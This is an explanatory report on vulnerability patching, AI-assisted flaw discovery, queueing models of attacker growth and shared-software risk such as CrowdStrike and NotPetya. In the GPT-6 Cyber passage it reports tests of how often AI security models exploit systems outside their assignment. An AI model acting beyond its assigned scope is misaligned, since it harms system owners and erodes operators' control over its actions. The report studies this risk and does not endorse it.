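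The amount of work has also grown, from 68.7 million instances recorded by Qualys in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025. The number still open after four weeks rose from 31 million to 184 million, but fell from about 45% to 35% of the total. Verizon suggests that the data may show a fixed limit, a "speed of light", for any patching process that depends on human approval, and Abbasi concludes that extra staff cannot close the gap. Qualys sells automated patching, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Organisations had also been getting faster every year until 2025, and one bad year is weak evidence of a fixed limit.

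### How soon attackers strike

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that in 2025 the mean time to exploit a vulnerability was −7 days, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before a patch existed. The figure was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Google's average can't be combined with Verizon's 43 days to show that attackers have a 50-day lead, because one figure is a mean, the other is a median, and they cover different sets of flaws. Google's average can include only flaws that attackers exploited, which leaves out the many that nobody ever uses, and a few flaws exploited months before their patches could pull it well below zero.

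Patching is still useful when the average is negative. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patches came out in late July 2025, and three more did so afterwards. Installing the patches quickly could have stopped those three. For a company like the food distributor, most of the danger comes after a patch is released, because a state's hackers are unlikely to single it out with a zero-day.

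Verizon's data show the state of defences before the most capable current models arrived. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the researchers blame the rise in exploitation more on organisations' growing inability to keep up with patches than on attackers' use of AI. They expect new models to make the problem worse.

### A queueing model of the race

The figures above measure each delay separately. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, published in October, put the delays into one model. It treats flaws as jobs that queue for repair, and it lets a crowd of attackers gather around each flaw while it waits. The model has six basic rates, all per unit of time:

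| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| γ (gamma) | Rate at which new flaws appear |
| δ (delta) | Rate at which defenders discover each existing flaw, so that discovery takes 1/δ on average |
| μ (mu) | Rate at which defenders can patch the flaws they have discovered |
| λ₀ (lambda-zero) | Rate at which attackers come to a flaw independently |
| λ (lambda) | Rate at which each active attacker draws in another |
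| θ (theta) | Rate at which each active attacker exploits the flaw and then leaves |

The difference between the last two, κ (kappa) = λ − θ, is the net rate at which the crowd grows.

The calculation starts with how long a flaw survives. Defenders take 1/δ on average to discover it, and it then joins a queue that they patch in order. If flaws arrive faster than defenders can patch them, the queue grows without limit. If the patching rate μ is greater than the arrival rate γ, the average time from joining the queue to a finished patch settles at 1/(μ − γ). This time depends on spare capacity, μ − γ, not on μ alone. If a team can patch 10 flaws a month and receives 8, each flaw spends an average of half a month in the queue, including the time spent patching it. If the team receives 9.5, the average rises to two months, even though the team works as fast as before.

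The next step is the number of attackers. At time *t* after the flaw appears, the expected number of active attackers is

n(t) = (λ₀/κ) × (e^(κt) − 1)

When κ is positive, the crowd grows like a debt with compound interest. Each active attacker exploits the flaw at rate θ, so multiplying n(t) by θ and adding up over the flaw's life gives the expected number of exploits. Averaging over all possible lifetimes then gives D, the expected number of exploits per flaw before it is patched:

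D = (θλ₀/κ) × [(g − 1)/κ − 1/(μ − γ) − 1/δ]

where g = δ(μ − γ) ÷ [(δ − κ)(μ − γ − κ)]

This formula holds only if δ and μ − γ are both greater than κ. Otherwise D is infinite. The number of unpatched flaws falls exponentially, at a rate set by the slower of discovery and repair, while exploitation of each remaining flaw grows exponentially at rate κ. If exploitation grows faster than the flaws disappear, the rare flaws that last longest contribute so much that the average is infinite, even though most flaws may attract little or no exploitation.

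Cosandal and colleagues also prove that a defender who can divide a fixed total speed between patching (μ) and discovery (δ) should set δ equal to μ − γ, where γ is the rate at which new flaws appear. With a total of 0.7 and new flaws appearing at 0.3, the defender should put 0.5 into patching and 0.2 into discovery. The proof assumes that an equal increase in speed takes the same resources for either task, which is unlikely in practice. But it explains why a defender who is slow at one task gains little by getting even better at the other.

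### When AI speeds up both sides equally

The paper's main example asks what happens if AI doubles the capabilities of attackers and defenders alike:

| Rate | Without AI | With AI on both sides | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ, attackers drawing in others | 0.40 | 0.80 | Yes |
| λ₀, attackers arriving independently | 0.40 | 0.80 | Yes |
| δ, discovery by defenders | 0.25 | 0.50 | Yes |
| μ, patching | 1.00 | 2.00 | Yes |
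| γ, new flaws | 0.80 | 0.80 | No |
| θ, exploitation per attacker | 0.25 | 0.25 | No |
| κ = λ − θ | 0.15 | 0.55 | |
| μ − γ | 0.20 | 1.20 | |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | Infinite | |

Without AI, the defenders are just fast enough. Patching is their weak point, with spare capacity (μ − γ) of 0.20 against attacker growth (κ = λ − θ) of 0.15. If AI doubles μ, λ and the rate of discovery but leaves γ and θ unchanged, patching's spare capacity rises sixfold to 1.20, so patching is no longer a problem. But attacker growth nearly quadruples, while discovery only doubles, to 0.50, and falls behind.

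The result depends on which rates stay fixed. If all six doubled, the same events would happen twice as fast, and the expected number of exploits per flaw would still be 34. If θ doubled along with the four rates in the example, κ would be 0.30, below both defensive rates, and the expected number would be finite. Cosandal and colleagues hold γ and θ fixed to isolate the effect of the other rates. The example therefore proves that an equal speed-up can make a working defence fail, but not that it usually does.

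The model's treatment of θ is also odd. AI should let each attacker exploit flaws faster, but in the model this can *reduce* the total number of exploits, because an attacker leaves after using the flaw once and stops attracting other attackers. Real attackers reuse flaws. The attacker behind the PaperCut campaign used the same ones against hundreds of organisations.

### What the model leaves out

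The model rests on several other assumptions that matter when applying its result to real networks. Defenders treat all flaws as equally urgent and patch them in the order they find them. Discovery and repair times follow exponential distributions, which make very long delays rare. The number of attackers has no upper limit. Attacks never alert the defender, although in reality defenders learn about some flaws through their exploitation. A flaw disappears once its patch is complete, so the model leaves out the weeks it takes thousands of organisations to install the patch.

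Cosandal and colleagues relax one of these assumptions in their rise-decay model. After attackers discover a flaw, their interest fades at a rate β (beta). At a time σ (sigma) after the discovery, each active attacker draws in others at the rate λe^(−βσ) instead of λ. No attackers arrive independently after the first one. The number of active attackers may grow at first, but it eventually shrinks, and the expected number of exploits stays finite however slow the defenders are.

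Verizon's data support the idea that attackers lose interest in the typical flaw over time. Culafi reports that the chance of renewed exploitation drops about 30 days after the most recent attack, and again at 90 days and about nine months. After a year, it is about the same as for a flaw that nobody has exploited. Attackers still use some flaws years later, however. The condition on κ is probably best read as a warning about those flaws and about the first weeks after a flaw becomes known, when interest can snowball.

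Simulations of at least a million flaws in each setting confirmed the paper's algebra but did not test its assumptions. In April, some of the same researchers (Yun and colleagues) had compared an earlier model with records of 4,410 flaws from 260 open-source projects, covering December 2016 to May 2024. They reconstructed how many flaws were open over time and fitted a queueing model, which matched the records almost as closely as resampled data did. But they fitted the model separately to each of about ten periods, which makes a close match easier to achieve. The records contain no attacks, and nobody has yet tested the attackers' half of either model against data.

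The same records are evidence against the exponential distributions in the later model. Patching times were "heavy-tailed", meaning that very long delays were far more common than an exponential distribution predicts. This makes the defenders' position worse, because the danger in the October model comes from flaws that survive unusually long. If the number of attackers grew exponentially, delays like these would make the average infinite for any positive κ. That is mostly a reason to doubt that the number of attackers would grow without limit.

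The April paper also gives an example in which AI makes everything four times faster, including the arrival of new flaws. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at about 41%, but the number of exploits per unit of time rises from 2.06 to 8.24. If AI speeds up only the attackers and the arrival of flaws, the number rises to 13.23. Expected annual loss depends on the number of exploits per year, so when everything speeds up, it can rise even if attackers exploit the same share of flaws.

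### How many flaws AI has helped to find

In the models, defensive AI that finds flaws in existing software raises δ, AI that writes patches raises μ, and AI that catches mistakes before release lowers γ. Defenders can also have early access to the most capable systems, an advantage that the models omit.

Project Glasswing is the largest attempt to use that advantage. Anthropic (2026) launched it in April with Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other partners, giving them access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public. By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they or Anthropic rated high or critical. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found with Claude Opus 4.6 two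 versions earlier.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members from over 15 countries, including companies in power, water and healthcare. By then, many partners were using the model to write patches and check new code before release.

In a similar scheme, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research, to selected customers of its Daybreak Red programme in November. The model helped find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). Anyone who wants to run such a model near systems in use also needs to know how often it exploits systems outside its assignment. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber avoided doing so 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

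Finding the 81 flaws was impressive, but it also suggests that one thorough search does not find every flaw in a large program. Mozilla had already fixed 271 vulnerabilities with the help of a very capable model, and a later model still found dozens of serious ones, though some may have been in new code. An attacker could use the next model to find flaws that remain.

### How many flaws maintainers have fixed

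Anthropic also scans open-source software on its own initiative and publishes running totals. Openwall (2026), a security project, recorded the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic's dashboard (2026) shows those for 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws that Anthropic knows maintainers have patched | 97 | 629 |
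| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of flaws awaiting a patch tripled, even though the share patched doubled. Over those five and a half months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The work is spread over hundreds of projects, and some keep up much better than others. If all the flaws went through a single queue, they would arrive faster than maintainers patched them, a case excluded from the October model as hopeless.

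Reported flaws are also a small share of what the models have found. By November the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck.

In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low because most reports were less than 90 days old, some patches had probably gone unnoticed, and maintainers were overloaded. The age of the reports no longer explains much. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 970 of the flaws reported by then would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of those reports were mistaken, because maintainers had asked Anthropic to send many findings without checking them first, and others described bugs that maintainers saw no need to fix.

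Critics doubt the figures themselves. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which will let outsiders check that nobody altered the details before their release. But the fingerprint doesn't show whether an unreleased finding is important.

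Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's public records in September and found that they disagreed. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but the detailed ledger listed only 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat these comparisons. Anthropic's own May figures also suggest that Claude overrates severity, since reviewers confirmed both the flaw and its severity in only 62% of the cases Claude had rated high or critical. When severity ratings come from the model alone, it is probably reasonable to reduce the count of "serious" flaws by 40–50%, which would still leave thousands.

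### Why repair is slower than discovery

Volunteers maintain much open-source software. AI finds real flaws faster than they can fix them, and it lets careless people send them plausible reports of flaws that do not exist. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports after poor and AI-assisted submissions overwhelmed the people checking them. HackerOne, a company that runs such reward schemes, paused new submissions to its programme for open-source software.

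Even good models add to the work of checking reports. According to Garrity, Mythos reported five flaws in cURL, of which three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability. This rate is much worse than Anthropic's 94%, though five reports are far too few to judge by.

Companies can patch code they own more easily because they do not have to persuade a volunteer to fix it or negotiate a disclosure date. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched in Anthropic's entire programme.

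This makes automated repair look promising where one organisation controls the code, tests and release. But an update that breaks the distributor's order system harms the company as much as a short attack would, so its IT department has good reason to test patches first. AI can speed up the testing too, though the records from Qualys suggest that much of the delay comes from waiting for approval and for a convenient time to restart machines.

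Finding more flaws also gives customers more patches to install. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, included over five times as many patches as usual in one release, and Microsoft expects its monthly totals to keep growing. Each patch stops attackers from using a flaw against customers who install it, but it also adds work for customers who already take 43 days to patch.

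### Patches that help attackers

A patch protects users who install it, but its release puts everyone else at greater risk because attackers can use it to find the flaw. Experts used to need days or weeks to turn that information into a working exploit, which gave users some time to install the patch. GLM 5.3's cheap Firefox exploits and the PaperCut campaign show how short that time can now be. The convention that researchers wait about 45 days before publishing the details gives users little protection if an AI system can work out those details from the patch on the first day.

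Open-source projects face a particular risk because their corrected code is often public before users receive the finished update. Keeping flaws secret for longer is also risky, because others may find them independently. Garrity counted 18 cases in which somebody had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. Attackers can rediscover flaws too, and better models improve their chances. The head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders in April has shrunk a great deal since November, when an open-weight model comparable to Anthropic's June model became available. Over 4,000 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by then had no known patch.

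Faster patching doesn't help old industrial equipment that no longer gets patches. In the model, μ is zero for such a machine, so better vulnerability discovery helps only if the owner isolates or replaces the machine.

### Which defenders gain

In practice, defenders can do better than the October model because they do not have to fix every flaw at the same speed. In June 2026, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days, citing the threat from AI. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* lists four criteria: whether the flaw is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are already using it, whether they can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them. At one large agency that CISA examined, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day category, and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade,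 according to CyberScoop.

A three-day deadline for 1% of flaws is demanding but feasible. If the criteria pick out the right 1%, an organisation can remove most of its risk while its average patching time hardly changes, so the improvement would not show up in Verizon's median. However, the second criterion depends on someone noticing an attack, and AI agents that exploit a flaw across hundreds of networks in an hour leave little time for that. Organisations can avoid this problem by patching a flaw before CISA lists it, but in 2025 they did so for only 12% of instances, down from nearly 17%.

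The timing of repair effort matters as well as the amount. In a simulation based on the open-source records, Yun and colleagues used a learning algorithm to decide when to spend a fixed repair budget, which cut the average number of open flaws by more than 90%. This figure is optimistic because the simulation lets any unit of effort fix any flaw, whereas a volunteer who knows one program cannot repair another.

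The balance between attack and defence will therefore probably differ between organisations. A browser maker or cloud provider can search its own code with the best models, write a patch and send it to all its users automatically. It may well end up safer than before AI. A school that runs somebody else's software on its own server has to wait for the patch and then find someone to install it. Before 2026, it could rely to some extent on attackers being slow too. Anthropic expects AI to favour defenders in the long run, once developers catch most flaws before releasing their software, but safer new releases will not help organisations that still run old versions.

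## How shared software spreads one failure to many organisations

An organisation can install every patch on time and still stop working because a supplier fails. A food distributor, for example, may use the same payroll service or accounting package as thousands of other companies. Their losses are then correlated, because one failure at the supplier can disrupt all of them at once.

### The same average loss and a different worst year

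Suppose that each of 1,000 firms has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, about 10 firms fail in a typical year, and in 99 years out of 100 no more than 18 do. Now suppose that the firms fail only when a supplier they all depend on fails, and that the supplier has a 1% chance of failing in any year. The average is still 10 failures a year, but in 99 years out of 100 no firm fails, and in the other year all 1,000 do.

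| Source of the risk | Average failures a year | Usual year | Chance that more than 100 firms fail in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely separate | 10 | About 10 | Practically zero |
| Entirely shared | 10 | None | 1% |
| Nine tenths separate, one tenth shared | 10 | About 9 | 0.1% |

Real risk is partly shared and partly independent, as in the last row. When a tenth of the risk is shared, losses in an ordinary year barely change, and ten years of records have a 99% chance of showing no sign of the sharing. Loss statistics from ordinary years are therefore a poor guide to the worst year.

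Insurance works well against independent risks because the losses average out. With a million independent firms, total losses in a year would rarely differ from the average by more than 3%. Adding more customers of the same supplier does not have this effect. The table also uses the same cost for every failure, but firms that fail together usually lose more.

### What organisations share

| Dependency | What organisations have in common | Case |
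|---|---|---|
| Identical software | The same program, with the same flaws | PaperCut campaign, 2026 |
| Embedded components | Open-source code inside many different products | Log4Shell, 2021 |
| Update channels | A supplier that can install new code on their machines | SolarWinds, 2020; CrowdStrike, 2024 |
| Cloud and identity providers | The computers that run their services, or the service that checks their staff's logins | Microsoft Azure outage, 2024 |
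| Payment and logistics links | A company that moves their money or goods | Maersk, 2017 |
| Cryptographic standards | The mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it | Weaknesses announced in December 2026 |

Embedded components are the hardest of these to see. Log4j is free code that records what a program does, and thousands of commercial products contain it. When a severe flaw in it, known as Log4Shell, became public in December 2021, many organisations did not know which of their products were affected. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in July 2022 that it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw. Most of the known harm was therefore the time organisations spent finding and fixing it. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

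An update channel gives one supplier direct access to all its customers. In 2020, hackers whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. The hackers then spied on about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies, or roughly 0.6% of the customers they could have reached. They wanted secrets, so they had reason to stay unnoticed, but an attacker who wanted to cause disruption would not have had that reason to hold back.

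A faulty software update can cause widespread disruption even without an attacker. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent one to its customers' Windows machines, about 8.5 million of which crashed and could not restart properly. That was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but nearly 60% of the 500 largest American companies were CrowdStrike customers. Airlines around the world cancelled 5,078 flights, 4.6% of those scheduled that day. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost about $5.4 billion.

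CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines one at a time by hand. Customers could not delay that kind of update. A supplier can limit such failures by sending each update to a small share of its customers first, but the other customers then wait longer for protection. That wait becomes more dangerous as AI shortens the time between the release of a patch and attacks on the flaw it fixes.

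CrowdStrike's failure was also easier to recover from than an attack would have been. The company explained how to repair the machines, and the data on them was intact. A cloud provider's failure can be even easier to recover from, since the provider can often repair it centrally. The day before the CrowdStrike failure, a fault in Microsoft's Azure cloud service left some companies in the central United States without access to their files and office software.

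### Supply-chain attacks in 2026

In 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a free library that programs use to connect to AI models. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), a group called TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's automated build system installed, and malicious code then ended up in two versions of LiteLLM.

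Those versions were available for only 40 minutes. The security firm CloudSEK estimates that in this time they affected about 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 of the automated pipelines that companies use to build and test software. The code exposed passwords and access keys, which attackers could use later to break into other systems. CloudSEK inferred these figures from indirect evidence and says they need independent checking. The estimate of 2,500 covers organisations that were exposed, whether or not they are confirmed victims.

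Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports that a worm compromised over 400 packages on npm, a public collection of software components. Developers' systems install those packages two billion times a month, but that is not a count of affected organisations. A single company's build system can install the same package thousands of times, and many of the installs may be of clean versions.

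AI seems to be making such attacks harder to spot. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, reports that Amazon has linked a surge in attacks on open-source software to North Korean hackers, who are using generative AI to disguise malicious code inside trusted packages. Better disguise makes an attack more likely to succeed and may delay its discovery. The number of organisations exposed still depends mainly on how many use the package and how quickly their systems install new versions.

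### NotPetya as an economic event

The best evidence on how losses spread between companies comes from NotPetya, a worm that Russian military intelligence released on 27 June 2017 to cripple Ukrainian organisations. It entered through accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used to file taxes, and reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. It looked like ransomware, but the attackers kept no record of the keys needed to unlock the files, so paying the ransom could not have recovered the files.

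Microsoft had already released a patch for one of the flaws that NotPetya used. But the worm could collect passwords on an unpatched computer and use them to spread to patched ones, so a company that had patched nearly all its machines could still lose most of them.

Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, identified eight publicly traded companies that NotPetya hit directly. Together, the companies reported about $1.8 billion in costs.

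| Company | Reported cost | Main disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | Manufacturing, research and sales, including vaccine supplies |
| FedEx | $400 million | Orders, deliveries and invoices at its European subsidiary, TNT Express |
| Maersk | $300 million | Container shipping and port terminals |
| Mondelez | $180 million | Global food logistics |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing at several sites |
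| Nuance | $92 million | Dictation and transcription services for hospitals |
| Beiersdorf | $43 million | Email at several sites, and delayed sales |
| WPP | $15 million | Limited, because its systems were not fully integrated |

Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days. Its shipping volume fell by only 20% because staff did most of the work by hand. Staff at its terminals in the port of New York and New Jersey went back to paper documents.

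Crosignani and colleagues studied the companies that depended on these eight. They found 233 customers and 320 suppliers, then compared the change in each one's profits with the change at unconnected firms of similar size in the same country and industry. For example, if one medical equipment manufacturer shipped with Maersk and a similar one used an unaffected shipping company, the change in the second manufacturer's profits would show roughly how the first's would have changed without the attack. The data covered 15,781 firms from 2014 to 2018.

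Relative to the comparison firms, the customers' annual profits fell by 1.3% of their assets, about a quarter of a typical firm's profit. Crosignani and colleagues put the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times what the eight companies lost. The journal version, *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023), also reports a fourfold increase.

The loss depended heavily on whether a customer had alternative suppliers. Profits fell by 2.9% of assets for customers with one to four suppliers in the same industry as the company that was hit, while customers with five or more had no measurable loss.

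The study found no significant effect on the eight companies' suppliers or on their customers' customers. The damage seems to have reached the companies' direct customers and largely stopped there. Affected customers spent their reserves and drew on bank credit at higher interest rates, but did not cut jobs or investment. Over the following months, they added new suppliers and later dropped some of the disrupted ones.

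This result is reassuring but limited, because NotPetya was a temporary shock during an economic expansion and banks could still lend. A larger attack that also disrupted banks might cut off the lending that kept NotPetya's losses from spreading further.

The fourfold figure is also much less certain than the finding that customers lost money. The study measured a fall in profits equal to 1.3% of assets, with a margin of error from roughly 0.1% to 2.5%. The paper's summary statistics reproduce the $7.3 billion total if profits themselves fell by 1.3%, which is a far smaller drop. Applying the measured drop to all the customers' assets would give a loss of more than $100 billion. That is hard to believe, because the largest quarter of customers own about 80% of those assets, and most giant companies would not lose a quarter of their profit because of one supplier.

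The study's total also leaves out losses at private firms, hospitals and government agencies, and all losses in Ukraine, where the attack did most harm. But it counts some sales that customers probably lost to competitors, which were not losses to the economy as a whole. Multiplying the direct losses from another attack by four may therefore give a poor estimate of its total.

### The monoculture argument and its critics

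A monoculture is a population of nearly identical organisms, such as a field of one potato variety, so a single disease can wipe it out. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that the world's computers had become a monoculture. At the time, Microsoft Windows made up 94% of consumer operating systems sold in the United States.

Geer and colleagues argued that an attack can threaten a whole society in two ways. It can disable something unique and essential, such as air traffic control, or it can spread from machine to machine without limit. A country can protect a few unique systems by spending enough on them. Spare machines protect against random faults but not against an attack that spreads, because a spare with the same flaw fails too. Geer and colleagues concluded that only variety in software would help, and proposed that no operating system should run on more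 than half of the computers in any critical industry or in government.

To illustrate the limit's effect, suppose each operating system has a 1% chance per year of a disabling attack. If 1,000 firms all use one system, there is a 1% chance of losing all of them. If half use a second system with independent flaws, there is about a 2% chance of losing 500 firms and only a 0.01% chance of losing all 1,000. The average loss stays the same, but serious attacks become more frequent and smaller.

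Dave Aucsmith replied in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003) that variety is expensive. An airline standardises its aircraft to save on purchases and maintenance, rather than buying many types in case one has a design fault. Companies standardise their computers for the same reason.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later found three flaws in its argument. First, he pointed out in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) that computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, firewalls and patches. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, he agreed that variety is costly, and argued that experts can secure one system better than less expert staff can secure two. Third, two systems provide far less variety than the hundreds of potato varieties grown in South America, and an attacker can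 enter a mixed network through its weakest part.

The last point applies mainly within a single organisation. If the food distributor runs two operating systems, an intruder may need a flaw in only one of them, so variety could make the company less safe. Variety between organisations still limits how many of them one flaw can disable. Companies have little reason to provide this variety voluntarily, partly because each would pay for it while much of the benefit would go to others.

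Whether uniformity is dangerous also depends on the type of attack. The US Air Force asked for advice on this when it planned to put the same software on all its desktop computers. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports the conclusions of a workshop of experts:

| What the attacker uses | Effect of identical systems |
|---|---|
| Mistakes in how someone set up a machine | Safer, because experts can prepare one good configuration for everyone |
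| Flaws in the software itself | More dangerous, because every machine has the same flaw |
| Misplaced trust between machines | Not a solution, though mixed systems can make it more likely that one compromised machine endangers the rest |

The workshop recommended uniform software combined with automated diversity, in which each computer randomly rearranges details of a program that do not affect what the program does. An exploit that relies on those details may then fail on most machines. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, call this combination "a very sensible defense". But it does not always work, and it often turns a break-in into a crash, which suits an office that wants to protect its files but not a power station that has to keep running.

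The workshop had no good data on how common each type of attack was, and the mix may have changed since. AI can make it cheaper to attack a second or third version of a program, as GLM 5.3's cheap Firefox exploits suggest. If such work stays cheap, modest software variety will slow attackers less than it did in 2003.

Organisations' shared dependencies now also extend beyond operating systems. Limiting the use of any one operating system would not have contained Log4Shell, because Log4j runs on all the common ones. Two companies with no visible software in common may still use the same component, cloud provider or security scanner, so operating system market shares are a poor measure of their shared risk.

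### How a few well-connected machines keep infections alive

The monoculture argument concerns which machines an attack can infect, but whether an infection lasts also depends on how the machines are connected. In the standard model from epidemiology, an infected machine infects its neighbours at one rate and recovers at another, and the ratio of the first to the second is the spreading rate. If every machine has a similar number of links, an infection persists when its spreading rate is above a value called the epidemic threshold, and dies out when it is below.

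In 2001, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, showed that this threshold can disappear when a few machines have a very large number of links. Their equations imply that

threshold = average number of links ÷ average of the squared number of links

The squares appear because a well-connected machine is both more likely to catch an infection and able to pass it to more neighbours. If each of 1,000 machines has 10 links, the threshold is 10 ÷ 100, or 0.1. If ten of the machines instead have 505 links each and the others have five, the average is still 10 links, but the average of the squares rises to 2,575 and the threshold falls to about 0.004. An infection can then persist at about one twenty-fifth of the spreading rate it needed when the links were evenly distributed.

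In a scale-free network, which is an extreme case, the share of machines with *k* links is proportional to k^(−γ), where the exponent γ (gamma) is usually between 2 and 3. As such a network grows, the average squared number of links grows without limit and the threshold approaches zero, so even a very slow-spreading infection can persist.

It may persist at a very low level, however. For the network that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated, in which machines had six links on average,

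share of machines infected ≈ 2 × e^(−1 ÷ (3 × spreading rate))

In the model, a spreading rate of 0.065 keeps about 1.2% of machines infected at any time, and halving the rate reduces this to about 0.007%. The model could therefore explain why most of the 814 computer viruses recorded from 1996 to 2000 stayed rare but took a long time to disappear. Some types typically survived for 14 months, although antivirus software that could stop them was usually available within days or weeks. The delay came mostly from users who had not installed the software, as with patches today.

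Real networks depart from this theory in several ways. Any real network is finite, so its threshold is low rather than zero. The threshold also depends on which machines link to which. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), a survey, describes early results in which these patterns of links restored a threshold. It also describes later work that found no threshold for exponents between 2 and 3 unless the patterns were more complicated. According to *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, infections behave as they do on ordinary networks if the exponent is above 4. In the model, a machine can also catch the same infection again after it recovers, but a patch would normally prevent this.

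Many of the networks through which malicious software spreads are not scale-free. In *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues examined four, and none was scale-free. Within a company, for example, almost every computer can contact every other one directly, so there are no hubs. An attacker can also change which network the software spreads through by changing how it finds its next victim.

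On a scale-free network, protecting the few best-connected machines can stop an epidemic. Balthrop and colleagues cite calculations that to do this, defenders would have to protect the best-connected 10% of users in a network of email address books, but 87% in a network of email traffic. They recommend throttling, which limits how quickly each machine can make new connections. The Nimda worm tried to infect about 400 new machines a second, while normal traffic to new web servers rarely exceeded one a second. A limit of one new connection a second would have slowed the worm by a factor of 400, so spread that took a day would have taken more than a year. Throttling works only if malicious traffic looks different from normal traffic, and it does nothing against a bad update from a trusted supplier.

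Protecting hubs makes more sense for supply chains. CrowdStrike's update went straight from one company to millions of machines, rather than spreading from customer to customer, so better testing at that company could have protected all of them. Customers also cannot switch suppliers in a day, so the links between suppliers and customers are much more stable than the paths a worm can take.

### Why firms spend too little on protecting each other

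A firm that secures its own systems can still suffer because another firm's are insecure. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studied how this affects whether firms invest in security. It began with airlines, which can screen their own passengers' bags but usually not the bags transferred from other airlines.

The simplest version has two identical firms. Each can pay *c* to remove the risk of a loss starting on its own premises, which has probability *p* and would cost it *L*. An unprotected firm also passes a loss to the other with probability *q*, and the other firm's spending cannot prevent this. In the paper's example, *p* is 0.2, *q* is 0.1, *L* is 1,000 and *c* is 185. The table gives one firm's expected cost.

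| | The other firm invests | The other firm does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| This firm invests | 185 | 285 |
| This firm does not invest | 200 | 280 |

If the other firm invests, investing is cheaper, at 185 instead of 200. If the other firm does not, *not* investing is cheaper, at 280 instead of 285. The firms can therefore settle into either of two stable outcomes, in which both invest or neither does, even though both would save 95 by moving from the second to the first. This happens whenever

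p × L × (1 − q) < c < p × L

which here means any price between 180 and 200. Below 180 both firms invest whatever the other does, and above 200 neither does.

The problem gets worse as the number of firms grows, and more so for computers than for airlines. A bomb destroys only one aircraft, so the expected loss that other airlines impose levels off at (1 − e^(−*q*)) × *L*, which cannot exceed 63% of *L*. But malicious software can copy itself to every machine. If each of 50 unprotected neighbours independently has a 10% chance of infecting a firm, protection that would be worth 200 to the firm in isolation is worth about 1, because the firm will almost certainly suffer the loss anyway. Kunreuther and Heal conclude that the incentive to invest approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

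NotPetya fits the model in one respect, since it infected patched computers through unpatched ones. But a firm can do much more about contagion than the model allows. It can divide its network, keep backups or practise working by hand, as the experiences of WPP and Maersk suggest. The model also treats several losses as no worse than one, which is reasonable for an aircraft but not for a firm that must compete with hundreds of others for help with repairs. Finally, the model assumes that *p* is fixed, but criminals who find one firm well protected may turn to another.

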